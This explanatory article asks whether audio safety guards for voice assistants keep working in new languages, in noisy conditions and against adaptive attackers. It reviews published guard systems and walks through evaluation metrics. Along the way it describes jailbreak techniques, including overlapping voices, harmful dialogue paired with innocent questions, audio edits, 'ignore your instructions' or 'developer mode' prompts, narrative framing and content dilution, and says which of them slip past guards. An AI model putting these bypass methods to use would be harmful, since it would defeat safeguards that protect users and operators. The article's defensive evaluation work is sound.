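# Do guard models for speech-enabled assistants generalise to new languages, acoustic environments and adaptive attackers?

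## What an audio guard model does and what it would mean for one to generalise

An audio guard model is a classifier that labels speech going into or coming out of an AI assistant as safe or harmful, so that the surrounding system can block the harmful part. Developers usually train the assistant itself to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate guard adds a second check that they can replace or adjust without retraining the assistant. Text assistants have had guards for several years. Audio guards appeared mostly in 2025 and 2026, as audio-language models (language models that take sound directly as input instead of a written transcript) came into wider use.

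The developers of these guards tend to report high accuracy, mostly on English and on studio recordings or synthetic speech from text-to-speech systems. Users also speak other languages and call from cars and kitchens, and a few try to get past the guard. How much of the reported accuracy holds under these conditions is disputed, and it may differ between new languages, new acoustic environments and adaptive attackers.

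### Where the guard sits

Suppose a caller tells a bank's voice assistant to ignore its instructions and reset an account password. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* documents one way to check that request before the assistant answers it. LiteLLM is a proxy server that relays traffic between an application and a model provider. The caller's audio goes to the provider, where a detector identifies when the caller stops speaking and a speech recogniser transcribes the words. The proxy passes the transcript to the guard. If the guard flags it, the proxy cancels any reply in progress and has the system speak a warning; otherwise, the proxy tells the assistant to answer. The guard in the documented example is a list of blocked phrases, but a trained classifier could replace it.

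All this depends on the assistant waiting before it replies. Voice systems normally start a reply as soon as the speaker stops, and OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, a guide for developers, warns that the transcript of the latest utterance can arrive after the reply has begun. LiteLLM therefore turns off automatic replies when a session opens, and OpenAI offers developers a similar setting. Waiting adds a pause before every answer, including answers to the great majority of callers, who want nothing harmful.

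A guard can also check the assistant's reply. In OpenAI's toolkit, output checks run on the transcript of the reply every 100 characters and again when the transcript is complete. Speaking a sentence takes longer than generating its text, so the check often, but not always, finishes before the user hears the words. The documentation of a text guard, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), warns that some harmful text has already been released whenever the guard catches a harmful reply, and suggests holding back a short buffer of output for the most serious categories. Checking the transcript also assumes that it matches the audio. In a *Bug Report* on OpenAI's community forum, a user of the voice model gpt-realtime-2 said that the model spoke nonsense while the log showed a normal answer, two or three times in about two weeks of testing. One user's report is weak evidence of how common the fault is, but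 an output guard that checks only the log would have passed those replies.

Many systems check both the user's input and the model's output. OpenAI advises developers to run input guards before the main model and output guards just before the reply leaves the system. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes a further layer of classifiers, run by the provider, that monitor live voice sessions and can halt them. However, input and output are becoming harder to separate. GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time, so a guard may have no clear end of turn at which to run. OpenAI checks those conversations as they happen, and the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call.

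### Four ways to build one

A transcript guard, also called a cascade, runs speech recognition first and then classifies the text. It keeps the words, and it lets developers reuse text classifiers and the large labelled text collections used to train them. It loses tone of voice, background sound and any sign of the speaker's age or identity, and when two people talk at once the recogniser may drop one of them. Recognition errors also carry over into the safety decision. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recogniser that writes "transfer 100" when the speaker said 1000. To prepare the text classifier for such errors, Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, turn training text into synthetic speech and back into text, so that the classifier learns from typical mistakes. An assistant that takes sound as input does not work from the guard's transcript,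 so the guard can clear one version of a request while the assistant acts on another. OpenAI calls the transcript a "rough guide" to what the user said.

A waveform guard classifies the sound itself, or features computed from it. A typical version cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, measures the energy in each frequency band and feeds the result to a pretrained speech encoder, which outputs a series of vectors. A small trained network turns the average of those vectors into a probability of harm. Whispering, a gunshot or a child's voice can all change the score, and the guard is fast because it does not have to wait for a transcript. However, it produces no explicit record of the words, and developers need labelled harmful audio, which is much scarcer than labelled text. Averaging can also dilute a short harmful phrase. In Ranjan and colleagues' design, the encoder outputs 1,500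 vectors for a 30-second input, so a one-second phrase supplies only about 50 of them, or 3 per cent of the average, although the encoder does spread some information between vectors. They count this smoothing as an advantage because, they argue, malicious intent usually runs through a whole utterance, but that fits a long rant better than a single planted instruction. A developer can also run a waveform guard and a transcript guard side by side, as Kang and colleagues do, and write rules that combine them, such as blocking a request when the first detects a child's voice and the second detects sexual content.

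A classifier on internal representations uses the assistant's own processing. Each of the assistant's layers produces vectors as it handles a request. The designer picks one layer, averages its vectors and trains a small classifier on the result. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) uses a layer where a sentence and its translation, or a clip and its transcript, have similar vectors. Because the guard and the assistant share one encoding of the sound, this design avoids the mismatch that affects transcript guards, and it adds little computation. But the classifier can use only the information that remains at the chosen layer, and a layer chosen because speech and text look alike there may well have lost the tone and background noise that distinguish speech from text. The design also requires access to the assistant's internals, so an outside developer who rents a proprietary model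 cannot use it. Anyone who changes the assistant will probably have to retrain the classifier.

An audio-language model can also act as a judge. It receives the recording, any accompanying text and a written policy, and generates a verdict. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGuard* (a different system from Verma and colleagues' OmniGuard), train such a model to give a label, a category of harm and a written reason. In principle, this kind of judge can consider speech, other sounds and text together. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, built theirs for recordings in which one voice talks over another, or harmless speech plays over the sounds of something harmful. In another case, two speakers discuss a weapon while the typed question asks only how to make the device they mentioned, so the question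 looks innocent until the guard combines it with the recording. A model that receives the sound may still not use it well. Kang and colleagues argue that these "monolithic judges" are costly, sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and tied to definitions of harm written for text.

### Counting the errors

All four designs can produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Take an invented guard and run it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless clips:

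| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 15 | 85 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 22 | 1 | 99 | 0.87 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the guard passes as safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags as harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate is 10 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 cuts the miss rate to 4 per cent but triples the false alarms. The better threshold depends on the application, and Ranjan and colleagues recommend a lower one for financial transactions than for general use.

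F1 squeezes both kinds of error into one number. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged clips that really are harmful, 90 of 95) and recall (the share of harmful clips that the guard flags, 90 of 100). Written in counts, with *TP* for harmful clips flagged, *FP* for harmless clips flagged and *FN* for harmful clips passed, it is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}=\frac{180}{180+5+10}\approx 0.92.$$

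F1 depends heavily on the share of test clips that are harmful. Suppose only one in 1,000 live requests is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, the same guard catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its F1 drops to about 0.03, although its miss rate and false-alarm rate have not changed. Those two rates are therefore safer to compare across datasets.

Two further measures describe the whole system, guard plus assistant. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful response. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, define it as

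$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(\tilde{x}_i,o_i),$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the *i*-th harmful request after the attacker has altered it, $o_i$ is the response, and *E* is 1 if an evaluator labels the response unsafe and 0 otherwise. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. At the threshold of 0.5, ten harmful clips get past the invented guard. If the assistant itself refuses six and complies with four, the attack success rate is 4 per cent against a miss rate of 10. If it also refuses three of the 95 harmless clips that reach it, the benign refusal rate is 8 per cent against a false-alarm rate of 5.

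A low attack success rate can thus be due more to the assistant's caution than to the guard, and partly to the assistant misunderstanding requests. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of spoken requests in five languages, labels a harmless reply "safe by accident" when the model misunderstood the request, and counts such replies separately from refusals. The distinction matters more as the language or the recording gets harder for the model to process. Papers also differ in how they define a successful attack. For some of their recordings, Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model says the audio is acceptable to play, for example to a small child, which is closer to a missed detection than to a harmful answer.

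### Language, acoustics and an opponent

A distribution shift is a difference between a guard's training data and the data it receives in use. In a language shift, people make requests in another language, in an unfamiliar accent, or by code-switching, which is mixing two languages within one utterance. A transcript guard can then fail in two ways, because the recogniser may transcribe the words incorrectly and the text classifier may misclassify a correct transcript.

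An acoustic shift changes the sound that reaches the guard but not the request itself. Traffic, echo, a poor microphone and telephone compression all do this. Because the correct label stays the same, a tester can take clips with known labels, degrade them and run the guard again. Producing natural speech in a new language takes more work.

Either shift can hurt a guard by moving its scores up or down together, or by mixing the scores of harmful and harmless clips. Suppose a noisy room lowers every score of the invented guard by 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard now behaves as it did at 0.8 in the quiet room, with 22 misses instead of 10. The developer can fix this by lowering the threshold. If the noise instead mixes the scores of harmful and harmless clips, no threshold will fix the problem. Even without noise, a threshold that suits one guard may not suit another. The documentation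 of *HaloGuard 2.0* recommends separate thresholds for its English and multilingual models because they tend to make opposite kinds of error.

An attacker can choose the language, accent, playback speed and added noise, and keep whatever works. If *m(c)* is the guard's miss rate under condition *c*, the relevant figure for ordinary users is the average of *m(c)*, weighted by how often each condition occurs. For an attacker who can search, it is closer to the largest *m(c)* they can reach, and a developer can improve the average without lowering that maximum. A static attack set is a fixed collection made without reference to the guard under test, so it samples *m(c)* only at conditions chosen in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker selects or tunes inputs in response to the particular guard, looking for the maximum.

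### Why a random split tests none of these

Developers most often evaluate a guard by shuffling one dataset, training on most of it and testing on the rest. The test clips are new to the guard, so the result shows whether it has merely memorised its training clips. But shuffling gives both portions the same mixture of languages, microphones, scriptwriters and attack types. Ranjan and colleagues divided 6,310 English clips, recorded by voice actors in studios, into 4,416 for training, 947 for validation and 947 for testing, with the same proportion of malicious clips in each. Because all the clips were studio recordings in English, the test could not measure how the guard performs in Hindi or over a telephone line, and they list both language and telephone audio among the model's limitations.

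If a guard model misses 10 of 100 harmful clips recorded in one studio, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its miss rate runs from roughly 6 to 17 per cent. Testing it on thousands more clips from that studio would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still apply only to speech recorded there.

Testing transfer requires keeping a whole condition out of training, such as every clip in one language or from one kind of room. Verma and colleagues train their text classifier on half of their languages and test it on both those and the unseen ones. Yang and colleagues hold out sources. For each category of attack, they exclude from the test the benchmark that inspired the training prompts, which checks whether the guard can handle requests from elsewhere. But the same three ways of combining sounds appear in both training and testing, so the test does not cover a new type of attack.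 Holding out an attack type would give stronger evidence of transfer, but it still would not test the guard against an adaptive attacker, because the held-out attacks would have been designed before anyone had probed the guard.

### Where the two sides part

Verma and colleagues and Kang and colleagues hold that guards can transfer to new languages. They reason that if a model already represents many languages, a guard can learn to separate harmful from harmless content using narrow data and still do so in languages outside that data. Feng and colleagues are sceptical, writing that guards "remain vulnerable to sophisticated audio perturbations". Savoldi and colleagues add that testing speech models of any kind only in English and with synthetic voices leaves dangerous gaps in what the tests cover.

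These positions overlap more than they seem to. Kang and colleagues also insist that transcripts omit important risks, and a guard could transfer well across languages and still fail against a determined attacker. The sides disagree first about what shared representations deliver. Two sentences with the same meaning may have similar vectors inside a model, but a classifier trained on one language may still separate harmful from harmless content incorrectly in another. They also disagree about test material. Kang and colleagues build their multilingual speech by machine translation and synthesis, whereas Savoldi and colleagues recorded volunteers because, they argue, synthetic voices need not reflect how people talk. Finally, the sides disagree about how much a good score on a static attack set should reassure anyone, given that an attacker can vary the same request until one version gets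 through.

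## The case that guard models transfer

Optimists expect guard models to transfer because a request's harmfulness depends on its meaning. A request for bomb-making instructions, for example, means the same thing in English or Thai, typed or spoken. If a large model represents that meaning in much the same way in each case, a guard that learns which representations are harmful in one language or medium has already learned most of what it needs for the others.

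Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, argue that models do represent meaning this way. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain combines information from regions specialised for sight, hearing and so on. They found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar vectors in a model's middle layers, and that researchers can decode those vectors into words of the model's dominant training language. SALMONN, an audio-language model, behaved similarly when it processed sound. Wu, Yu and colleagues also intervened on the vectors directly, and could use English to steer a model that was processing another language. That is better evidence than similarity alone, because a model could hold similar vectors without using the similarity.

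### Why a boundary would carry over

The step from shared meaning to a transferable guard is a matter of geometry. Suppose a simple guard gives a request with vector *h* the score $f(h)=w\cdot h+b$ and blocks it when the score is above zero. Speaking the request instead of typing it moves the vector by some amount $\delta$, and the score changes by

$$f(h+\delta)-f(h)=w\cdot\delta,\qquad |w\cdot\delta|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

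The request is certain to keep its label if $\delta$ is shorter than the request's distance from the boundary, $|f(h)|/\lVert w\rVert$. So the optimists only need the difference between the speech and text vectors to be small compared with a typical request's distance from the boundary. That is plausible for blatant requests but much less so for borderline ones.

Proponents can also argue that a guard might generalise better if it uses the assistant's internal representations. Verma and colleagues adopt a common explanation of why translated or spoken requests get past an assistant's own refusals, which is that the assistant learned its abilities from very diverse data but learned to refuse from a much narrower set. It can therefore answer some harmful requests that it has not learned to refuse. If the assistant understands a request well enough to answer it, its internal representations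 must contain the meaning, and the guard could use them to detect harm. If the meaning is missing, the assistant probably cannot give much useful help, so the guard would be weakest on the requests where the assistant is least dangerous. Consistent with this, Verma and colleagues found that their guard tends to be more accurate in languages where the underlying model is better at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

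### Finding the shared layer

OMNIGUARD, the guard that Verma and colleagues built, turns this argument into a procedure. They begin by looking for the layer at which a clip and its transcript are most alike. For *N* pairs, let $e_i$ be the *i*-th transcript and $l_i$ the matching clip (or, when they compare languages, a sentence and its translation). Emb gives the vector at the layer in question, averaged over the input, and CosSim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The layer's U-Score is

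$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathrm{CosSim}\big(\mathrm{Emb}(e_i),\mathrm{Emb}(l_i)\big)-\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{CosSim}\big(\mathrm{Emb}(e_i),\mathrm{Emb}(l_j)\big).$$

In an invented example with two sentences, the transcripts have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to their own clips and 0.3 and 0.2 to each other's clips. The U-Score is the average for matching pairs minus the average for mismatched pairs, or 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. The score subtracts the mismatched average because some layers give every pair a high similarity. If matching pairs averaged 0.95 and mismatched pairs 0.93, the score would be only 0.02, and the high similarity would be useless for telling meanings apart.

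For speech, Verma and colleagues computed the score on 636 clips with transcripts, using LLaMA-Omni, an audio-language model with 8 billion parameters. The score peaked at layer 21 of 32. They then left LLaMA-Omni unchanged and trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, to separate harmful from harmless vectors at that layer. They trained it on 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, converted to speech with Kokoro, an open text-to-speech model. This small dataset was enough, which suggests that LLaMA-Omni's vectors already largely separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

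The choice of layer seems to matter. In the text version of the guard, the layer with the highest U-Score averaged 73.4 per cent accuracy on four toxicity datasets, against 68.3, 64.4 and 59.1 per cent at three other layers. But middle layers may simply hold the most usable information about meaning, whether or not they align languages. Verma and colleagues also made this comparison only for text.

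On nine spoken tests, OMNIGUARD's accuracy ran from 82.03 to 98.85 per cent, with an average of 93.09:

| Test set | Source of the speech | Harmless items | Accuracy on speech (%) | Accuracy on English text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAH | Came with the benchmark | None | 91.14 | – |
| SafeBench, male voice | Not stated | None | 94.4 | – |
| SafeBench, female voice | Not stated | None | 93.8 | – |
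| HarmBench | Kokoro | None | 95.98 | 92.0 |
| Forbidden Questions | Kokoro | None | 90.42 | 93.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Kokoro | None | 97.0 | 93.0 |
| SALAD-Bench | Kokoro | None | 94.21 | 90.2 |
| Jigsaw toxicity | Kokoro | About half | 82.03 | 93.2 |
| AdvBench | Not stated | None | 98.85 | 90.0 |

Kokoro thus produced the training speech and at least five of the nine tests. A classifier could have done well on those five partly by learning how Kokoro pronounces alarming words. The 350 spoken questions in AIAH use different voices. They come from *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (2024), which reported that several open audio-language models had an average attack success rate of 69.14 per cent on harmful spoken questions. OMNIGUARD caught 91.14 per cent of the AIAH questions, about three points below its average on the four harmful-only sets voiced by Kokoro. The comparison is rough because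 the questions differ as well as the voices, but the guard does not seem to depend heavily on a familiar voice.

A bigger problem is that eight of these nine tests appear to contain only harmful clips, so a guard that flagged every clip would score 100 per cent on them. For several of these sets, the evidence comes from a rival text guard that labelled almost everything safe. It scored close to zero on translated versions of HarmBench, Forbidden Questions, SimpleSafetyTests, SALAD-Bench and AdvBench, but about 49 per cent on Jigsaw. On the harmful-only sets, accuracy is just the share of harmful clips that the guard catches, and OMNIGUARD misses between about 1 and 10 per cent of them.

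Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, is the only one of the nine that can be used to measure false alarms, and OMNIGUARD had its lowest accuracy on it, 82 per cent. At that accuracy, the guard flagged about 31 per cent of the harmless comments if it caught 95 per cent of the toxic ones, or about 18 per cent if it caught 82 per cent. Either rate would be high for a voice assistant. The text version scored 93.2 per cent on the same data, but it appears to use a much larger model, so speech may not be the whole reason for the gap.

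Verma and colleagues gave harmful and harmless requests, disguised as Python code, to a text guard trained only on English. Its accuracy was close to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. After they retrained the guard's small network with fewer than five examples of the new format, accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The guard's decision boundary had not transferred, but the representation contained the information needed to learn a new one. Retraining may be almost as good as transfer for a developer who spots a failure quickly, but it is less useful against an attack that nobody has noticed yet.

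### Training without speech

Although OMNIGUARD emphasises a shared layer, its audio classifier was trained on speech, so the audio experiment does not test whether a boundary learned from text holds for speech. Zhu, Wen and colleagues came closer to testing this with a different system, a reasoning judge also called OmniGuard. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts text, images, video and sound, and trained it on more than 210,000 examples. Another model, given the correct labels, wrote the explanations that OmniGuard learned to give with its verdicts.

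They then trained four more versions, each without one of the four kinds of input, and tested each on the kind it had missed. On two spoken tests, the version trained without audio reached an F1 of 65.1 out of 100, while the versions trained with audio averaged 64.6. The 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 54.8 before any safety training. So training on text, images and video improved the guard's performance on speech by about as much as training that included speech. Zhu, Wen and colleagues attribute the slightly lower 64.6 average to the version trained with audio but no text, which did worse on spoken requests. This too fits the optimists' argument, since it implies that the guard learns about harmful speech partly from written examples.

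The version of OmniGuard trained without audio had never encountered speech, but it had seen many similar requests in writing. One of the two audio tests consists of requests from WildGuardMix, a text safety collection, read out by a synthesiser. OmniGuard's text training included more than 86,000 examples from the same collection, labelled according to the same rules. The experiment is good evidence that a safety boundary learned from text can also work on speech when everything else stays the same.

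The other audio test, the English part of a speech toxicity dataset called MuTox, is much harder. The fully trained 7-billion-parameter OmniGuard had an F1 of 87.8 on the spoken WildGuardMix requests but only 43.7 on MuTox, even though its training included 13,617 MuTox clips. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, scored 38.7 on MuTox. Calculations from the published F1 and accuracy figures suggest that about one MuTox test clip in six is toxic, and that OmniGuard misses roughly 40 per cent of the toxic clips and wrongly flags about a fifth of the others. Because OmniGuard scores so low on MuTox even with audio training, it is less impressive that it does as well without it.

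Zhu, Wen and colleagues also argue that explanations help a guard transfer. They trained one version on labels alone and another on labels with explanations. Adding explanations raised the average F1 on audio slightly, from 63.7 to 65.8. The results on AIAH are more relevant because the training data contained no examples from it. The version trained on labels alone was less accurate there than the base model, while the version trained with explanations was more accurate. AIAH has only harmful questions, so the second version could have improved partly by flagging more questions in general, whether or not they were harmful.

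In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained guard models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on 181,000 examples with written reasoning. They then sampled eight answers to each example and trained the model further on those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They rewarded correct verdicts on both the user's request and the assistant's reply, and reduced the reward for overlong reasoning when both verdicts were correct. On five audio benchmarks, the two models had average F1 scores of 85.92 and 86.00, compared with 83.59 for Qwen3-Omni, a general model with 30 billion parameters and no special training as a guard.

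The 2.4-point lead is modest, and part of it comes from MuTox and another of the five benchmarks, which also supplied training data. On the other three, weighted by size, the larger guard's lead shrinks to about 1.2 points. On one of these, NVIDIA's Nemotron audio set, both guards did slightly worse than Qwen3-Omni. This set appears to be a spoken version of the Aegis 2.0 text benchmark, which has the same number of requests, 1,928. GuardReasoner-Omni's F1 was about 87 on the text and 80 to 82 on the speech. Qwen3-Omni scored 80.3 on the text and 82.4 on the speech, so poor audio is unlikely to explain the guards' drop. More probably, some of what they learned about harm was tied to written input. On this evidence, most of a guard's skill transfers from text to speech, but the loss can be as large as the advantage it gained from safety training.

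### Attacks that were not in the training data

A new kind of attack is a harder test than a new form of the same request. Yang and colleagues trained SALMONN-Guard to recognise harm in mixtures of sounds, then tested it on attacks of a different kind. They built it by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on 8,545 harmful and 1,828 benign clips. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves.

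The harmful clips follow the three recipes of SACRED-Bench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built alongside the guard. In speech overlap, the harmful voice is faster and quieter than the other voice, which supplies an innocent pretext. Sound overlap plays harmless speech over audio from violent, criminal or sexual videos. The dialogue attack pairs a harmful conversation with an innocent-looking typed question. In a small test, two human listeners detected the harmful content in 98 per cent of the speech overlaps and 96 per cent of the sound overlaps.

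| Attack | Training clips | Test clips | Attack success, base model (%) | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Attack success, SALMONN-Guard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech overlap | 6,640 | 400 | 99.78 | 37.25 | 12.93 |
| Dialogue | Under 1,000 | 717 | 87.02 | 63.93 | 14.08 |
| Sound overlap | Under 1,000 | 1,364 | 100.00 | 88.56 | 5.16 |

These figures are more reliable than any overall rate. The paper's abstract and the one Yang and colleagues supplied for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning both give an overall attack success rate of about 20 per cent, but the results table gives 11.32 per cent. Weighting the three rates by the stated numbers of clips gives about 9 per cent, which is consistent with the combined error rate of 7.74 per cent that the paper reports when it includes the harmless clips.

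SALMONN-Guard did better on the dialogues than its attack success rate suggests. Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model fails to refuse, even if it has misunderstood the question and produced nothing useful. SALMONN-Guard gave a harmful answer to only 2.15 per cent of the dialogues, and misunderstandings made up the other 11.93 points of its rate. Harmful answers made up 55.12 of the 63.93 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google. Still, a guard that misunderstands a dialogue has not detected the harm in it, and a more capable assistant behind the guard might have understood it.

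SALMONN-Guard raised no false alarms on 400 harmless clips, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be just under 1 per cent. The clips also seem to have been easy. Qwen2-Audio, an older model that missed every overlap attack, had a false-alarm rate of only 1.25 per cent, as would any model that approves nearly everything. The harmless set is a control for the two overlap attacks and has no harmless counterpart to the dialogues, such as two people discussing a crime novel.

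The evidence for transfer comes from two attack families that Yang and colleagues left out of SALMONN-Guard's training. Speech insertion combines speech with typed text. Speech editing applies 18 changes, such as a different speed or added noise, to each of 100 spoken requests. Of 246 insertion attacks, 57 (23 per cent) succeeded against the base model and none succeeded against SALMONN-Guard. The success rate for editing attacks was 33 per cent against the base model and 3 per cent against the guard. Yang and colleagues conclude that the guard has learned general principles of malicious audio manipulation, and theirs is one of the strongest published results in favour of transfer in audio guards.

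SALMONN-Guard may instead have learned to refuse anything that sounds tampered with, which would also produce scores close to zero on both new attacks. More than four-fifths of its training clips were harmful, and most of those contained manipulated or layered sound. The test cannot rule out this explanation because it included no harmless clips with the same edits. Running the 18 edits on 100 harmless questions and counting the refusals would take little work and would largely settle the matter.

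The editing test also covers only 100 requests, each edited in 18 ways to make 1,800 clips. If the 3 per cent is a share of clips, the 54 failures could come from as few as three requests or as many as 54. If they came from 54, an attacker who can try all 18 edits could get more than half of the requests through.

### One judge or several detectors

The argument from shared meaning does not cover harm that lies in the voice or the background sound rather than the words. SALMONN-Guard addresses this by training one model on all three together. Kang and colleagues designed AudioGuard with separate components because they think these will adapt better to new settings.

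One component, SoundGuard, works directly on the audio, without a transcript. It uses a pretrained encoder, originally built to tell speakers apart, and a small network on top that gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of a long list of cues. These include a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire, screams or a break-in. Training normally changes only the small network. The other component transcribes the recording with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and passes the text to TextGuard, a version of Google's Gemma 3 language model that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise 15 categories of harmful content.

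Written rules then combine the scores. If $s_k$ is the score for sound cue *k* and $c_\ell$ the score for content category $\ell$, a rule *r* applies when every score it mentions reaches its threshold:

$$\phi_r=\bigwedge_{k\in S_r}(s_k\ge\tau_k)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{\ell\in C_r}(c_\ell\ge\tau_\ell).$$

Here $S_r$ and $C_r$ are the cues and categories that the rule uses, and each $\tau$ is a threshold. With both thresholds at 0.5, a clip that scores 0.8 for a child's voice and 0.6 for sexual content triggers the rule that combines them, but a clip that scores 0.8 and 0.4 does not.

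Kang and colleagues expect AudioGuard's separate components to transfer better than a single judge for two practical reasons. First, a single judge needs recordings labelled for both sound and meaning, which are expensive to collect, whereas TextGuard can learn from ordinary text and SoundGuard from clips labelled only for their voices and sounds. Second, applications differ in what they need to catch. A voice-cloning service mainly needs to check whose voice it is copying, while a chat service mainly needs to check the words. To move a single judge from one to the other, a developer has to rewrite its prompt, which may take the model outside the conditions it was trained for. With AudioGuard, the developer can change a rule, raise a threshold or switch off a component without retraining anything.

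The results are encouraging but limited. AudioGuard was more accurate overall than five general audio-language models on its makers' benchmark and on four others, and training TextGuard only in English also improved its performance in 16 other languages. Training on transcripts with typical recognition errors raised TextGuard's accuracy on the makers' speech tests from 91.7 to 94.8 per cent. However, those errors came from synthetic speech, and a recogniser may make different ones when the speaker has a strong accent or the telephone line is bad.

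Rules that require several cues at once can miss more when conditions change. Suppose, for illustration, that two detectors each catch 90 per cent of what they should and that their errors are independent. A rule that needs both catches 81 per cent. If a noisy line lowers each detector to 80 per cent, the rule catches only 64 per cent. Requiring both also reduces false alarms, from 5 per cent for each detector to 0.25 per cent for the pair, so the design is better at avoiding false alarms than at catching everything. On the makers' own benchmark, average accuracy stayed above 80 per cent for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 but fell to about 36 per cent at 0.1 and 40 per cent at 0.9, which leaves some room for scores to drift in a new setting.

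It is still unclear whether several detectors transfer better than one judge. Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard, whose components were trained for the task, with general models that they had only prompted to act as guards. SALMONN-Guard is a single judge trained for the task, and it handled two kinds of attack that were not in its training data. A fair comparison would train both designs on the same data and test them on the same unfamiliar recordings, including harmless ones.

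## The case that reported accuracy reflects the training data

A classifier trained on harmful and harmless recordings learns whatever distinguishes the two sets. If the harmful recordings also differ in vocabulary or recording style, the classifier can score well without learning much about harm, and a test drawn from the same sets will not expose the problem. Sceptics suspect that this explains a good part of the accuracy that guard developers report. The most direct evidence concerns VoiceSHIELD-Small, a waveform guard that both its developers and an outside team have tested.

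### Ninety-nine per cent on studio clips

Ranjan and colleagues published VoiceSHIELD-Small in March 2026. It uses the encoder of Whisper-small, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. They kept the encoder's weights frozen and trained only a small classifier that takes the average of the encoder's vectors as input. The classifier has about 130,000 of the model's 88.6 million parameters.

Security researchers wrote the harmful sentences, and voice actors recorded them in studios. Most are attacks on the voice assistant itself, in which the speaker tells it to ignore its instructions, poses as an administrator, tries to switch it into a "developer mode" or asks for a customer's card number. A fifth category is commands with odd intonation or background noise. The examples of safe clips are requests for the weather, a timer, a reminder to buy milk and a joke. A list of phrases such as "password",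 "system prompt" and "API key" would separate many of the harmful examples from the safe ones without any machine learning.

The guard classified 99.16 per cent of 947 test clips correctly, missing 7 of 300 harmful clips (2.3 per cent) and flagging 1 of 647 safe ones (0.15 per cent). The miss rate stayed between about 1.6 and 2.3 per cent at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, so the guard must have given most clips a score near 0 or 1. This could mean that the guard handles difficult material well or that the test was easy. Ranjan and colleagues do not mention keeping actors or scripts apart when they divided the clips, so the same voices and very similar sentences may appear in both training and testing. They got nearly the same F1 when they repeated the training on five different divisions of the data, but every division drew on the same studio recordings.

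Ranjan and colleagues' analysis of the guard's eight errors fits the sceptics' account. Four of the seven missed clips had loud background noise, for example from a restaurant. Two were ambiguous phrases of under two seconds, and one was a prompt injection of a kind absent from the training data. The one false alarm had a non-native accent and two people talking at once. So at least six of the eight errors involved noise, an unfamiliar attack or unusual speech. The noise is puzzling because they also describe all their audio as studio quality with minimal background noise. The noisy clips may belong to the fifth category. Readers can't calculate the guard's miss rate in noise from these errors without knowing how many noisy clips it got right.

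Besides the restriction to English studio audio, Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not document the actors' accents or measure the effect of echo or poor microphones. They also warn that their guard model cannot detect attacks fundamentally different from those in its training data, and recommend using it as one of several layers of defence.

### The same guard on other people's requests

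Two months later, Feng and colleagues tested VoiceSHIELD-Small on requests that its developers had not chosen. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public text benchmark, and converted them to synthetic speech in the voice of a middle-aged man with a neutral accent. They ran the clips through ten open audio-language models, with and without the guard. If the guard flagged a clip, the system returned a fixed refusal. Another language model labelled the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 for harmful answers and 0.81 for refusals).

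They also built a static attack set by having a language model rewrite each harmful request in three ways. A literal attack adds orders to ignore the rules or not to refuse. Narrative framing gives the assistant a role that requires it to carry out the request. Content dilution places the request among unrelated harmless tasks.

| Harmful request | Average length (words) | Attack success without guard (%) | Attack success with guard (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
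|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 38 |
| Literal attack | 49 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 98 |
| Narrative framing | 58 | 37.6 | 16.2 | 57 |
| Content dilution | 64 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 8 |

The last column is roughly the share of otherwise successful attacks that the guard stopped. It stopped nearly all the literal attacks but almost none of the diluted ones. The guard also made little difference when attackers could try up to 20 different voices and languages for each request.

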